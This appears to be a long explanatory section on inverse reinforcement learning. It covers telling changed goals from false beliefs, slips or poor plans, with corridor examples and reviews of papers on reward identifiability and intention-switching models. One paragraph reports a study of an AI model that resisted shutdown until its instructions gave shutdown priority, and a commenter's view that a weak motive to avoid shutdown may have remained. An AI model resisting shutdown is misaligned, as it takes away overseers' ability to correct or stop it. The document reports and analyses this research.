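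A better objection is that the theorems allow too many planners, including ones that act the same way whatever the agent wants and ones that consistently choose what it dislikes. Nobody thinks people plan like this. If the observer considers only planners that are reasonably good at getting what the agent wants, the observer can conclude that an agent that walks steadily to B and stops there probably doesn't want to be at A. The models in the earlier sections can infer goals because they restrict the planner in this way.

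Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that such restrictions help, but they argue that the observer can't get them from behaviour alone. They call assumptions of this kind, about what people want or how they plan, *normative assumptions*. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorems don't show that the assumptions have to be elaborate or controversial. A mild one, that people don't generally work against their own wishes, would be enough to exclude the person who always does what they most dislike.

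But no assumption about planning can separate the two histories in the corridor, because both agents plan perfectly and differ only in what they want and believe.

### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust show how little a policy reveals about wants and beliefs together, even when the observer knows that the agent chooses by a form of the Boltzmann rule. They count the numbers in a policy and compare them with the numbers the observer needs to infer. The observer needs the agent's rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads, and its *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. With |S| states and |A| actions, the counts are:

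- Policy: |S|(|A| − 1)
- Discount factor, rewards and beliefs: 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions. In each state the policy gives four probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only three are free. That makes 30 numbers for the whole policy. The unknowns are:

- 1 discount factor
- 30 rewards, if one action in each state serves as a baseline for the other three
- 400 beliefs, one for each combination of a state, an action and a possible next state

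The observer would have to work out 431 unknowns from 30 known numbers. The formula counts slightly too many unknowns, because the beliefs about each action have to add up to 1. Correcting for this still leaves 391 unknowns, 360 of which are beliefs. This is why the economists' assumption of rational expectations helps so much.

The count exaggerates the difficulty in a simple setting. An agent in the corridor knows that a step to the left takes it one position to the left, so the observer doesn't have to infer that belief. But even an observer who knew all the agent's beliefs and its discount factor could not determine its rewards from its policy. Without a baseline action there are 40 unknown rewards, and the policy provides only 30 numbers, which leaves 10 free, one for each state.

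Cao and colleagues show exactly what this freedom consists of. They study a close relative of the Boltzmann agent that also places some value on keeping its choices random. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state s, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of being in that state:

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

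Here γ is the discount factor, and the sum is the expected value of the next state, s′.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has β = 2 and is heading for B. If v(s) is set to 0 everywhere, the formula gives a reward of about −0.01 for each step to the right and −2.01 for each step to the left. These rewards describe an agent that has no destination but dislikes walking left. Between the two ends of the corridor, it behaves exactly like an agent that wants to reach B. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give an everyday example in which someone moves from one place to another, either because they like the new place or because they dislike the old one.

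The difference may not matter as long as the surroundings stay the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the right model of a Boltzmann agent, every reward function that fits its policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. A helper could therefore use any of them to choose the right policy in those surroundings. The guarantee doesn't hold in new surroundings. If the cafe at B moved to the left end of the corridor, the agent that wants to go there would turn round, but the agent that dislikes walking left would not. So observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its rewards.

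### Rewards that change over time

To detect a change of goal, the observer has to let the rewards vary from one moment to the next, which adds many more unknowns. Shehab and colleagues restate the result of Cao and colleagues for this case. The observer can now pick a number for every state at every time, and each choice gives a different sequence of reward functions. With β = 1, the formula becomes

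rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × vₜ₊₁(s′)

where v is 0 after the last step. All these sequences produce the same policy. With 10 states, 4 actions and 7 steps, there are 280 rewards to find and the policy provides 210 numbers. The observer is left with 70 free numbers instead of 10.

An agent's rewards can change without any change in its behaviour. For example, an agent with constant rewards and no discounting might be given a penalty of 5 for arriving at position 9 on its third step, then a bonus of 5 for whatever it does next. The penalty and bonus cancel, so the agent has no reason to act differently. But its reward function has changed three times: when the penalty appeared, when the bonus replaced it, and when the bonus ended.

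An observer can add as many changes of goal as they like to any explanation. They can't always remove them all, because some policies don't fit any constant reward function if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the observer knows how it plans. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the sequence of reward functions with the fewest changes, which adds an assumption about the agent. If the agent's beliefs may also be false, even a change that seemed necessary may not be. In the corridor, the agent that wrongly thinks B has closed turns round without changing its goal.

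### Assuming the wrong kind of agent

So far the observer has either known how the agent plans or made no assumption about it. In practice, an observer assumes some model of the agent, and the model is always at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine how much harm this can do. Let R* be the agent's true reward function, and let g be the process that turns it into behaviour. The observer assumes a different process, f. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at a reward function R that satisfies

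f(R) = g(R*)

The inferred reward function R fits the behaviour perfectly, so the observer gets no warning that R may be wrong. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a particular error if R is always close to the true reward function R*. They measure the distance from 0, where the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they are as far apart as possible.

The Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong β. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling all the rewards, which doesn't change how they rank policies. An observer who overestimates β will think the agent cares less about everything than it does, but will still be right about what it prefers. The theorem assumes that the agent's rewards are constant and that the observer knows its whole policy. As described earlier, an observer with the wrong β can still see changes of goal that never happened when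 it judges from a few steps and allows the goal to change.

The model is not robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake about it can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. An example helps to explain why. Suppose the agent loses 900 units of reward when it enters a certain state and gains 1,000 one step later. If its discount factor is 0.90, the later gain is worth 900 on entry, and the two cancel. If its discount factor is 0.91, the later gain is worth 910, so each visit brings a net gain of 10, which could easily outweigh everything else the agent wants. With larger losses and gains, an even smaller difference in the discount factor would have the same effect.

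Similarly, if an agent is even slightly wrong about where its actions lead and the observer overlooks this, the observer can badly misjudge what the agent wants.

These theorems are about the worst case. They show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not that the reward functions of real people do. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small inaccuracy in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error, but their proof relies on an agent with preferences so weak that it acts almost at random. An agent with the opposite preferences, equally weak, would behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate expect such agents to be rare.

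The observer can also assume the wrong kind of discounting. In an example from Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefit (30). It discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home.

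An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to explain an unused gym membership as an error, a loss of interest in exercise, or a wish to have a membership for its own sake. Using the right model of discounting makes these explanations unnecessary, but it doesn't remove all ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that observing an agent that discounts hyperbolically generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to determine which policy would be best for it.

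## Assumptions about how often goals change

In the bare corridor, an agent that changes its goal and an agent that wrongly decides B has closed make the same moves with the same probabilities. An observer who has to choose between these explanations, as a helper does, must add an assumption. Under the common assumption that goals rarely change, the agent probably has a false belief, but under another common assumption, that beliefs match the facts, it must have changed its goal.

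### Three ways to break a tie

Assuming that goals persist means giving the switch probability h a small value. Suppose the observer thinks that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of changing its goal and a 4% chance of acquiring the false belief. When the agent turns round, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the false belief over a new goal. Without some such assumption, an observer could interpret every small deviation as a new goal. But if the assumption is wrong, more data may not correct the error, because a false belief and a new goal predict every later step equally well. A helper might keep telling the agent that B is open long after the agent has stopped wanting to go there.

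An observer who assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs are accurate, can measure how often each action leads to each state and treat those frequencies as the agent's beliefs. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, this removes all 360 unknown beliefs. In the corridor case, B is open and the observer assumes the agent knows it, so the observer concludes that the agent must have changed its goal. The assumption doesn't require the agent to know everything. An agent that correctly thinks B closes one day in ten can still set out, find it closed and turn back. But if the agent has misremembered the opening hours, the observer will wrongly conclude that it no longer wants to go to B. A helper would then say nothing, although telling the agent the correct hours would send it back to B.

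Accurate beliefs and a known discount factor still leave 40 rewards to infer from the 30 numbers in the policy. An *anchor action* is an action whose reward the observer already knows, and one anchor in each state supplies the ten missing numbers. Rawat and Rust explain how the other rewards follow. Suppose the agent in the corridor is at position 6 on its way to B, β is 2, and the observer knows that a step to the right costs 1. Ignoring the agent's occasional errors, the calculation goes like this:

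1. Walking to B costs 6, so a step to the right has a value of −6.
2. The agent steps right about 55 times as often as left. By the Boltzmann rule, the two values differ by log(55)/2, or about 2, so a step to the left has a value of −8.
3. A step to the left leads to position 5, which has a value of −7. The step itself must therefore cost 1.

If the observer wrongly assumes that steps to the right are free, the same calculation makes a step to the left cost 2. These rewards fit the agent's behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions in new circumstances. If someone offers the agent a ride from position 6 to B at a cost of 3, the agent should accept, because walking costs 6. The observer expects it to refuse, because the observer assumes that walking there is free.

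When rewards can change over time, the observer needs an anchor in every state at every step. In the earlier seven-step example, these anchors remove all 70 free numbers, along with any penalties and bonuses that cancel out. But an anchor's own reward may change. Suppose the observer assumes that resting is always worth nothing. If the agent gets tired and resting becomes more attractive, the observer will conclude that everything else has become less attractive.

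### The fewest changes that fit

Shehab and colleagues, who look for the reward sequence with the fewest switches, also assume that goals persist, but they don't need a value for h. Their algorithm works backwards:

1. Start with the last step, which some reward function always fits.
2. Extend the interval backwards for as long as a single constant reward function fits all of it.
3. When none does, record a switch and start a new interval that ends there.
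4. Repeat until the intervals reach the first step.

Suppose the policy in the corridor favours moving right from every position for the first four steps, then moving left from every position for the last three. One constant reward function can explain the last three steps, but none can explain both those steps and the fourth. The algorithm therefore places one switch, between the fourth and fifth steps.

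Shehab and colleagues prove that making each interval as long as possible, working back from the end, never leaves a remainder at the beginning that requires an extra switch. Whether a constant reward function fits an interval does not depend on what the agent expects to gain afterwards, because the same adjustment to the rewards at every step can make up for any difference in that expectation. Each interval, counted from the end, therefore reaches at least as far back as the corresponding interval in any other solution, so no other solution can have fewer switches.

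The tests of the algorithm used simulated agents in a 5 × 5 grid. Each run, or *trajectory*, lasted 50 steps, and the rewards changed at five randomly chosen steps. The observer estimated the policy by counting how often the agent took each action in each square at each step. The table gives averages over ten sets of reward functions. The last column measures how well the inferred intervals match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

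| Trajectories | Switches found (true number: 5) | Match with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The algorithm undercounts when data are scarce because it has to allow for errors in the estimated policy. It accepts any reward function that fits within a margin, which for each action's probability is

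√(log(20,000) / 2n)

where n is the number of actions the observer has seen in that square at that step. If the agent visits all squares equally often, 200,000 trajectories provide 8,000 actions for each square and step, and the margin is about 2.5 percentage points. With 8,000,000 trajectories it is about 0.4 points. Now suppose the reward of an action that the agent takes 20% of the time rises by 0.1. Its probability rises by about 1.6 points. With the smaller data set this change is within the margin, so a constant reward function still fits and the algorithm has no reason to report a switch.

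The algorithm's count of switches is best read as a minimum, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate. If they aren't, the algorithm may count a turn caused by a false belief as a switch. More data bring the count closer to the true number, but even perfect knowledge of the policy wouldn't reveal a switch that leaves behaviour unchanged.

The simulated agent also switched goals at the same five steps in every run, whereas people and animals change their minds at different moments on different days. Averaging their behaviour at each step would mix these changes together and hide when each one happened.

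### Learning when switches happen

Other methods need only a few hundred trajectories, because they assume that a small number of reward functions recur. A mouse, for example, might have one for finding water and one for going home. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about how the mouse switches between reward functions.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the rewards change gradually. Their reward function is a weighted sum of *goal maps*, each of which assigns a reward to every place:

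rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ × u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ × u₂(s) + …

The maps u are fixed, and the weights α change by a small random amount at each step. In recordings of thirsty mice in a labyrinth, the method found a water map and a home map. Water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds.

All the trajectories share the same weights, so these smooth curves are poor evidence that any single mouse's motives changed smoothly. If one mouse suddenly lost interest in water after four seconds and another after eight, the shared weights would still change gradually.

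In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) let the agent's intention change at different times in different trajectories. The agent always has one of a few *intentions*, each with its own reward function, and the chance of moving to another intention depends only on the current one. This resembles M2, the model of changing goals that Baker and colleagues tested, except that the method learns the reward functions and the switch probabilities from the data. It alternates between computing how probable each intention is at each step, given the current estimate of the reward functions, and using these probabilities to improve that estimate. The first calculation uses forward and backward passes like those for M2.

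Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had a 30% chance of changing its intention whenever it ran into a barrier. Their method predicted the agent's moves better than Ashwood and colleagues' method did, and also did better on the mice. They conclude that intentions change in sudden steps. But in the simulation, their method predicted better even when both methods used a single intention, so part of its lead came from how it estimates rewards, not from switching.

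A mouse that has just reached the water is more likely to want something else next than one still on its way. SWIRL, the method introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), represents this by letting the chance of a switch depend on the agent's position as well as its intention. Rewards can also depend on the last few places the agent has been, so that arriving at the water can be rewarding while staying there is not. The computation required grows quickly with the number of places remembered. In a maze with 127 places, remembering two at a time means tracking 16,129 combinations.

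Sheng and colleagues use a small recurrent neural network instead, which reads a path one step at a time and keeps a running summary. From this summary, their method, PRISM, gives each intention k a weight fₖ, and then calculates

P(intention k at step t | path) ∝ fₖ(path so far) × πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

where πₖ is the Boltzmann policy for that intention's reward function. A switch can therefore depend on something that builds up over time, such as tiredness.

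Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had explored a labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours in the dark. One dead end supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and tested each fitted model on trajectories it had not seen. They used three intentions, which they call water, home and explore. PRISM's average test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%. Guessing among the four possible moves would give 25%.

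### Does a better fit mean more goals?

PRISM's lead may partly come from its network's inputs. At each step, the network uses the mouse's current move as well as its position to weight the intentions. If the test score uses those weights, the model has already been given the move it is supposed to predict. For example, if one intention always turned left and another always turned right, the network could choose the matching intention every time and score almost perfectly without predicting anything. In SWIRL, the chance of each intention depends only on what happened before the move.

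PRISM's score also keeps rising as Sheng and colleagues add intentions. On the mouse data, it goes from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three because the gains shrank after that and because the task had two obvious purposes, drinking and going home, which left exploration as the third.

They made a similar choice with recordings of robot arms controlled by people. The score was still rising at six intentions, but they show results for four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. The four are approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. A person who uses a robot arm to move a cup has the same goal throughout, so most of these intentions are stages of a plan. Similarly, a mouse that goes to the water and then home may have had one plan with two stops.

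Zhu and colleagues describe an older family of methods that infer the number of intentions, but often create redundant ones and switch rapidly among them. Other researchers dealt with this by making the intentions "sticky", which assumes that goals persist. PRISM makes a similar assumption in the labyrinth, where it penalizes quick changes in the weights. The long, tidy segments it finds there are therefore partly a result of the penalty.

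An observer with the wrong rule for when goals switch can be right that an agent's goal changed, but wrong about what the goals were and when they changed. Ke and colleagues' simulations illustrate this. Their agent alternated between seeking water and going home, and was more likely to switch after reaching the water or home. It could drink only once per visit. They fitted four versions of their method, all of which predicted the agent better than a model with one constant reward function. But only the version with both position-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards recovered the true rewards accurately. The versions that ignored position when predicting switches were also less accurate and less consistent at dividing the paths into water and home segments.

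That agent did switch goals, but a model with several intentions can also fit better than a model with one when the goal never changes, for instance if the agent is sometimes distracted. None of the four methods has a separate setting for noise. Because a lower β has the same effect as smaller rewards, a period of distraction looks like a new intention with weak preferences. Suppose an agent in the corridor always wants B and usually has a β of 2, but walks at random for a fifth of its steps. The best model with one goal and one noise level has an average log-likelihood of −0.36 per step. Adding a second intention with no preferences could raise this to −0.21 if the distracted steps were labelled. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the model has to infer the distraction from the path.

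The explore intention in the labyrinth has no main destination, and its preferred moves are less clear than those of the other two intentions. It could represent curiosity, but it could also include times when the mouse was less careful.

A similar doubt arises about the people studied in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), which used Zhu and colleagues' method to analyse 2,938 players of public goods games. In each round, players choose how much money to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money. In the model, a player's intention was either cooperative or selfish. For the 21.4% of players the paper calls "Switchers", the chance of changing intention was between 39% and 48% per round.

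Hausladen and colleagues interpret frequent switching as active experimentation with both strategies. But when the chance of a switch is close to 50%, the intention in each round is almost a coin toss, and a player who has one intention but chooses erratically would look much the same. Earlier studies attributed the behaviour of many hard-to-classify players to confusion or random error.

Switchers made up 41% of players in 7-round games, 34% in 10-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. The researchers suggest that people settle on a strategy as they gain experience. People who were confused at first would also become steadier as they came to understand the game. A 7-round game offers only six chances to switch, which makes it hard to measure how persistent anyone's intentions are.

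### When learning looks like a new intention

All four methods assume that the agent knows how its surroundings work. They have no variable for a change of belief, so if the agent learns something and changes course, they are likely to record a change of intention.

Another of Sheng and colleagues' experiments illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that sets out across a 5 × 5 grid towards the far corner. Each time the agent hits a barrier, a hidden "frustration" counter goes up by one. The chance that the agent gives up and heads back is 15% when the counter is at one, 30% at two, and so on up to 90%. The counter resets to zero after the agent switches goals. From 1,024 trajectories, PRISM recovered both intentions well. In the paper's example path, the inferred intention changed sharply after repeated barriers, as it should.

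An agent with constant goals could produce similar data. Suppose it wants to reach the far corner but would rather go home if there is no way through, and it doesn't know whether there is one. Each barrier it meets makes a way through seem less likely, until heading back becomes the better choice. An agent that starts out more confident that there is a way through will try for longer.

If the frustrated agent has one chance to give up after each barrier, it first turns back after one barrier in 15% of runs, after two in about 26%, after three in 27% and after four in 20%. A group of learning agents with the right mix of initial confidence would turn back at the same points in the same percentages of runs. PRISM would probably report a change of intention for both kinds of agent, although the learning agents have kept their original goal.

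Letting goal switches depend on the agent's history doesn't solve the problem of telling them from changes of belief. The agent's beliefs also depend on its history, so a method that makes better use of the past can also use goal switches to imitate changes of belief more closely.

The real mice didn't know where the water was at the start of the night, so a thirsty mouse's search for it could look like exploration for its own sake. Ashwood and colleagues selected trajectories that resembled one another, which happened to exclude roughly the first 25 from each mouse. They welcomed this because they were not studying learning. Sheng and colleagues divided up the raw recordings, which presumably include this early period.

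Even when a mouse knows the labyrinth well, its beliefs can change at the water port, because no more water is available for up to 90 seconds after a drink. A mouse that leaves may have had enough, or it may still be thirsty and know that the port is dry for now. The models that PRISM beat in the labyrinth either had a single constant reward function or allowed switches as PRISM does. None combined constant goals with changing beliefs, so the comparison couldn't distinguish a mouse that had lost interest in water from one that was waiting for more.

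## Observations and tests that separate the explanations

If a thirsty mouse leaves a dry water port and comes back as soon as the port refills, it was probably waiting for more. If it stays away for an hour, it had probably drunk enough. The table lists what each of the four explanations predicts for an agent that was heading for one goal and then turned towards something else.

| Observation | New goal | Slip | Poor plan | False belief |
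|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists on the new course | Yes, to the new goal | For a step or two | Until it has what it lacked | Until it has what it lacked, or to the end if it thinks the old goal is out of reach |
| Returns to the old course | Only if the goal changes back | Soon | Later | Later, or not until it learns the truth |
| Repeats the error in the same situation | There was no error | Rarely | Often, unless it learned from the first attempt | Yes, until it learns the truth |
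| Turns just after seeing something | Only if the sight gave it the new goal | Only by chance | If the sight reminded it of a missing step | Usually |
| Shows surprise on arrival | No | Perhaps, at where it has ended up | Little, since it knew about the obstacle | Yes |
| Changes course when told a fact | Rarely | Only to correct itself sooner | If the fact reminds it of a missing step | Yes, if the fact corrects the belief |

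Continued movement along the new course soon rules out a slip. Separating a new goal from a poor plan takes longer, because the poor planner also keeps to the new course until it has fetched the key. A new goal and the false belief that B has closed explain the movement equally well all the way to A.

A return to the old course is strong evidence against a new goal. If the agent comes back after one step, it probably slipped. If it comes back with the key, it may have planned badly or had a false belief about the door.

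Surprise can separate those last two. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, uses the term "reverse appraisal" for working back from an emotion to a mental state:

P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires)

Suppose an agent that expected an open door looks surprised at the lock 80% of the time, and one that knew about the lock does so 10% of the time. A surprised look then makes the odds of a false belief over a poor plan 8 times higher. Infants seem to draw similar conclusions. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants aged 12 to 18 months looked longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one, but this difference shrank or reversed after someone else looked surprised. Looking for surprise doesn't help identify the agent that thinks B has closed, because that agent never gets to B.

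### Telling the agent a fact

If an observer can't tell whether the agent has a new goal or falsely believes that B has closed, the observer can try correcting the belief without asking the agent what it wants.

Let the two explanations have even odds when the agent is back at position 7, and let someone tell it that B is open. If it has the false belief, it turns back towards B with probability 0.9. If it has a new goal, it does so with probability 0.05. The probability of the false belief is then:

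- after the agent turns back, (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95
- after it carries on, (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

The test can also lead the two observers to favour the same explanation, even though one started with odds of 4 to 1 for a changed goal and the other with 4 to 1 for the false belief. If the agent turns back, the first observer's odds become 4.5 to 1 for the false belief and the second's become 72 to 1. If it carries on, both favour a changed goal.

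These figures depend on how the agent responds to the message. The agent may not trust the speaker, or the message may change what the agent wants, for instance by reminding it how good the coffee at B is. The table gives the probability of the false belief if half the agents with that belief ignore the message, and if 40% of the agents that had switched to A switch back to B because of the message.

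| | Agent turns back | Agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Half ignore the message | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Message wins back 40% | 0.69 | 0.14 |

If the agent might distrust the message, that mainly weakens the evidence from its carrying on. If the message might persuade it to turn back, that mainly weakens the evidence from its turning back. The message also tests only the agent's belief about whether B is open. An agent that thinks the corridor is blocked at position 11 will carry on to A even if it accepts that B is open.

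Economists run tests like this on large groups of people, giving some of them a fact and checking whether their choices change. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews the problems that arise. People may doubt the source, especially if the information is far from what they believed. They can react emotionally to being corrected, and raising a subject can itself draw their attention to it. Some may also try to do what they think the researcher wants.

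Haaland and colleagues recommend measuring beliefs before the message, and often afterwards. They also discuss giving the comparison group different information on the same subject, so that both groups have the subject in mind. In the corridor, the observer could tell some agents only that B is at the right-hand end. If these agents turn back as often as those told that B is open, the mention of B caused them to turn back.

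A clear instruction can likewise hide a motive instead of removing a misunderstanding. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an AI model that stopped resisting shutdown once its instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had misjudged its priorities. One commenter objected that the model may still have had a motive to avoid shutdown that was too weak to outweigh an explicit instruction.

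### What the agent could see

A record of what the agent could see can partly substitute for a test. Suppose an out-of-date notice at position 10 lists B as closed, and half of all agents heading to B read and believe it. If goals change at random on 1% of steps, an agent that turns away from B at position 10 is about 50 times as likely to have believed the notice as to have changed its goal.

The content of the notice matters as well as its position. An advertisement for the cafe at A, or the sight of a friend through a window, could produce the same turn by giving the agent a new goal.

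People readily use such records, as they did with the student and the food trucks, and infants may too. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports an online study in which infants watched rabbits look for a toy that had moved to a new box. Infants looked more at the rabbit that opened the new box when the rabbits knew about the move, and more at the one that opened the original box when the rabbits didn't know. The preferences were small, at 58% and 57%, where 50% would mean no preference.

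Even a complete record of what an agent saw is not enough to establish why it acted, because the agent may overlook something in plain view, or notice it and fail to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies AI models moving through a grid world described in text, where researchers know exactly what information each model has received. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs and preferences and found that these did not always match the models' actions.

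### The same situation again

Repeated observations separate random errors from lasting causes. For example, a careful agent might reach a fork where the left-hand path is shorter. It goes right through random error 2% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that it wrongly believes the right-hand path is shorter, in which case it goes right 90% of the time. The first time it goes right, a random error is about twice as likely as the false belief. If it goes right again the next day, the false belief is about 20 times as likely as two random errors.

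A habit, a regular errand or the same poor plan would also explain the second day. The observer has to vary the situation to separate these. In the corridor with the locked door, a single repeat may be enough. An agent that was wrong about the door has now seen the lock and should fetch the key first, while one that knew about the lock but doesn't think ahead may walk to the door again. This works less well with people, who tend to learn from failed plans too.

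In the bare corridor, the observer can put up signs with the correct opening hours. This separates the rate at which the agent changes its goal (h) from the rate at which it comes to believe that B has closed (m), which repeated trips alone couldn't do. If the agent turned round on 5% of steps before the signs went up and on 1% afterwards, then h is about 1% and m was about 4%. This assumes that the agent reads and trusts the signs, and that they don't make B more attractive.

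Even very young children can use patterns of success and failure in this way. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* describes research in which infants who could not yet talk used the pattern of other people's successes and failures to infer why they themselves had failed. It also describes toys with a yellow button that plays music and a red one that does nothing. If an adult presses the red button, they have probably chosen the wrong one, but if the yellow button fails, the toy is probably broken. Two- and three-year-olds seem to use such knowledge when deciding how to help.

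### The same agent in different surroundings

An observer can also learn what an agent wants by watching it in a different environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square called x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, a square on some of its routes, but less than x. Seeing the same routes again doesn't show which is true. In a second maze, its behaviour shows that it values y. In a third, it prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

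If the observer can design any surroundings at all, a few are enough. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

1. *Find the best and worst states.* The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can test many pairs, so each experiment halves the list of candidates.
2. *Place the other states between them.* In each remaining state, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it prefers staying to an even gamble, the state is worth more than the midpoint. The next experiment offers better odds, and so on.

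With 100 states, it takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to place all the others to within about 1% of the range. The observer still can't learn the units of the agent's rewards or whether the agent gets the same bonus in every state, but neither affects what the agent does.

This method assumes an agent that never makes errors. Cao and colleagues show that for an agent that chooses by a form of the Boltzmann rule, two sufficiently different environments are typically enough. One environment leaves a number v(s) free for every state. With two there are two sets of numbers, v₁ and v₂, but both must lead to the same rewards:

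(1/β) × log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ × Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) × v₁(s′) = (1/β) × log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ × Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) × v₂(s′)

With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 40 equations for 20 unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that a computer can check. The observer can recover the rewards, apart from a constant, if and only if the equations determine 19 independent combinations of the 20 unknowns. In a grid with 100 squares, the researchers met the corresponding condition by changing only how often moves went astray.

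Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't fully recover an agent's rewards, however many environments they try, if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, an agent may be happier on dry days, but it can't affect the rain, so its choices don't reveal this preference. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. In a grid with changeable wind, watching four agents with the same rewards under different wind patterns was enough to work out the best policy for a new pattern.

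All three papers assume that the rewards are the same in every environment, and that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices and how each environment works. The agent must also know how each environment works, or it will plan for an environment different from the one it is in.

An observer who assumes constant rewards can draw the wrong conclusion when an agent's goal changes between environments. Suppose the agent walks right on Monday, towards a cafe at the right-hand end. Overnight the cafe moves to the left-hand end, and on Tuesday the agent walks right again. The observer will conclude that the agent never cared about the cafe and likes the right-hand end. But the agent may have wanted coffee on Monday and a book from the library at the right-hand end on Tuesday, or it may still want coffee and not know that the cafe has moved.

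The result from Cao and colleagues allows for cases where no single reward function fits both environments. The observer then knows that at least one premise is wrong, but not which one. Monday and Tuesday are not such a case, because a constant liking for the right-hand end fits both days. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent while its environment changes over time, but they require its rewards to stay fixed. Moving the cafe back to B is a partial check, since an agent whose goal has changed for good may not behave as it did on Monday.

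### Choices between outcomes

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that a different kind of data can separate what people want from what they believe. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the one they prefer. In the model, the person gives each clip a score:

score = the sum of the rewards in the clip + V(final state)

V is what the person expects to gain after the clip ends, so it reflects any false beliefs they have about what would happen next. The person is more likely to choose a clip with a higher score.

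A false belief is easiest to tell from a change of goal when both clips end in the same state, because V then cancels. Suppose both clips start and end at position 11. In the first, the agent steps into the cafe at B, drinks a coffee and steps out again. In the second, it walks to position 10 and back. Someone who wants coffee but thinks B has closed should still choose the first clip, because it shows the agent drinking coffee, while someone who no longer cares about coffee has no reason to.

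Marklund and Van Roy prove that enough choices reveal the person's goals even if V is wrong and the clips end in different states. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent those goals and that the person judges every clip by imagining its continuation in the same way. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. It needed fewer when the clips ended in the same state.

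The result depends on how people choose. If they judge each step by how close it comes to the best possible step, and they are wrong about what is possible, none of the three learning methods in the paper reliably recovers their goals. People must also be able to tell from a clip whether it gives them what they want, and the rewards must stay constant while they answer. To detect a change of goal, an observer would need separate sets of choices from before and after the change, and thousands of choices is too many to ask of someone walking down a corridor.

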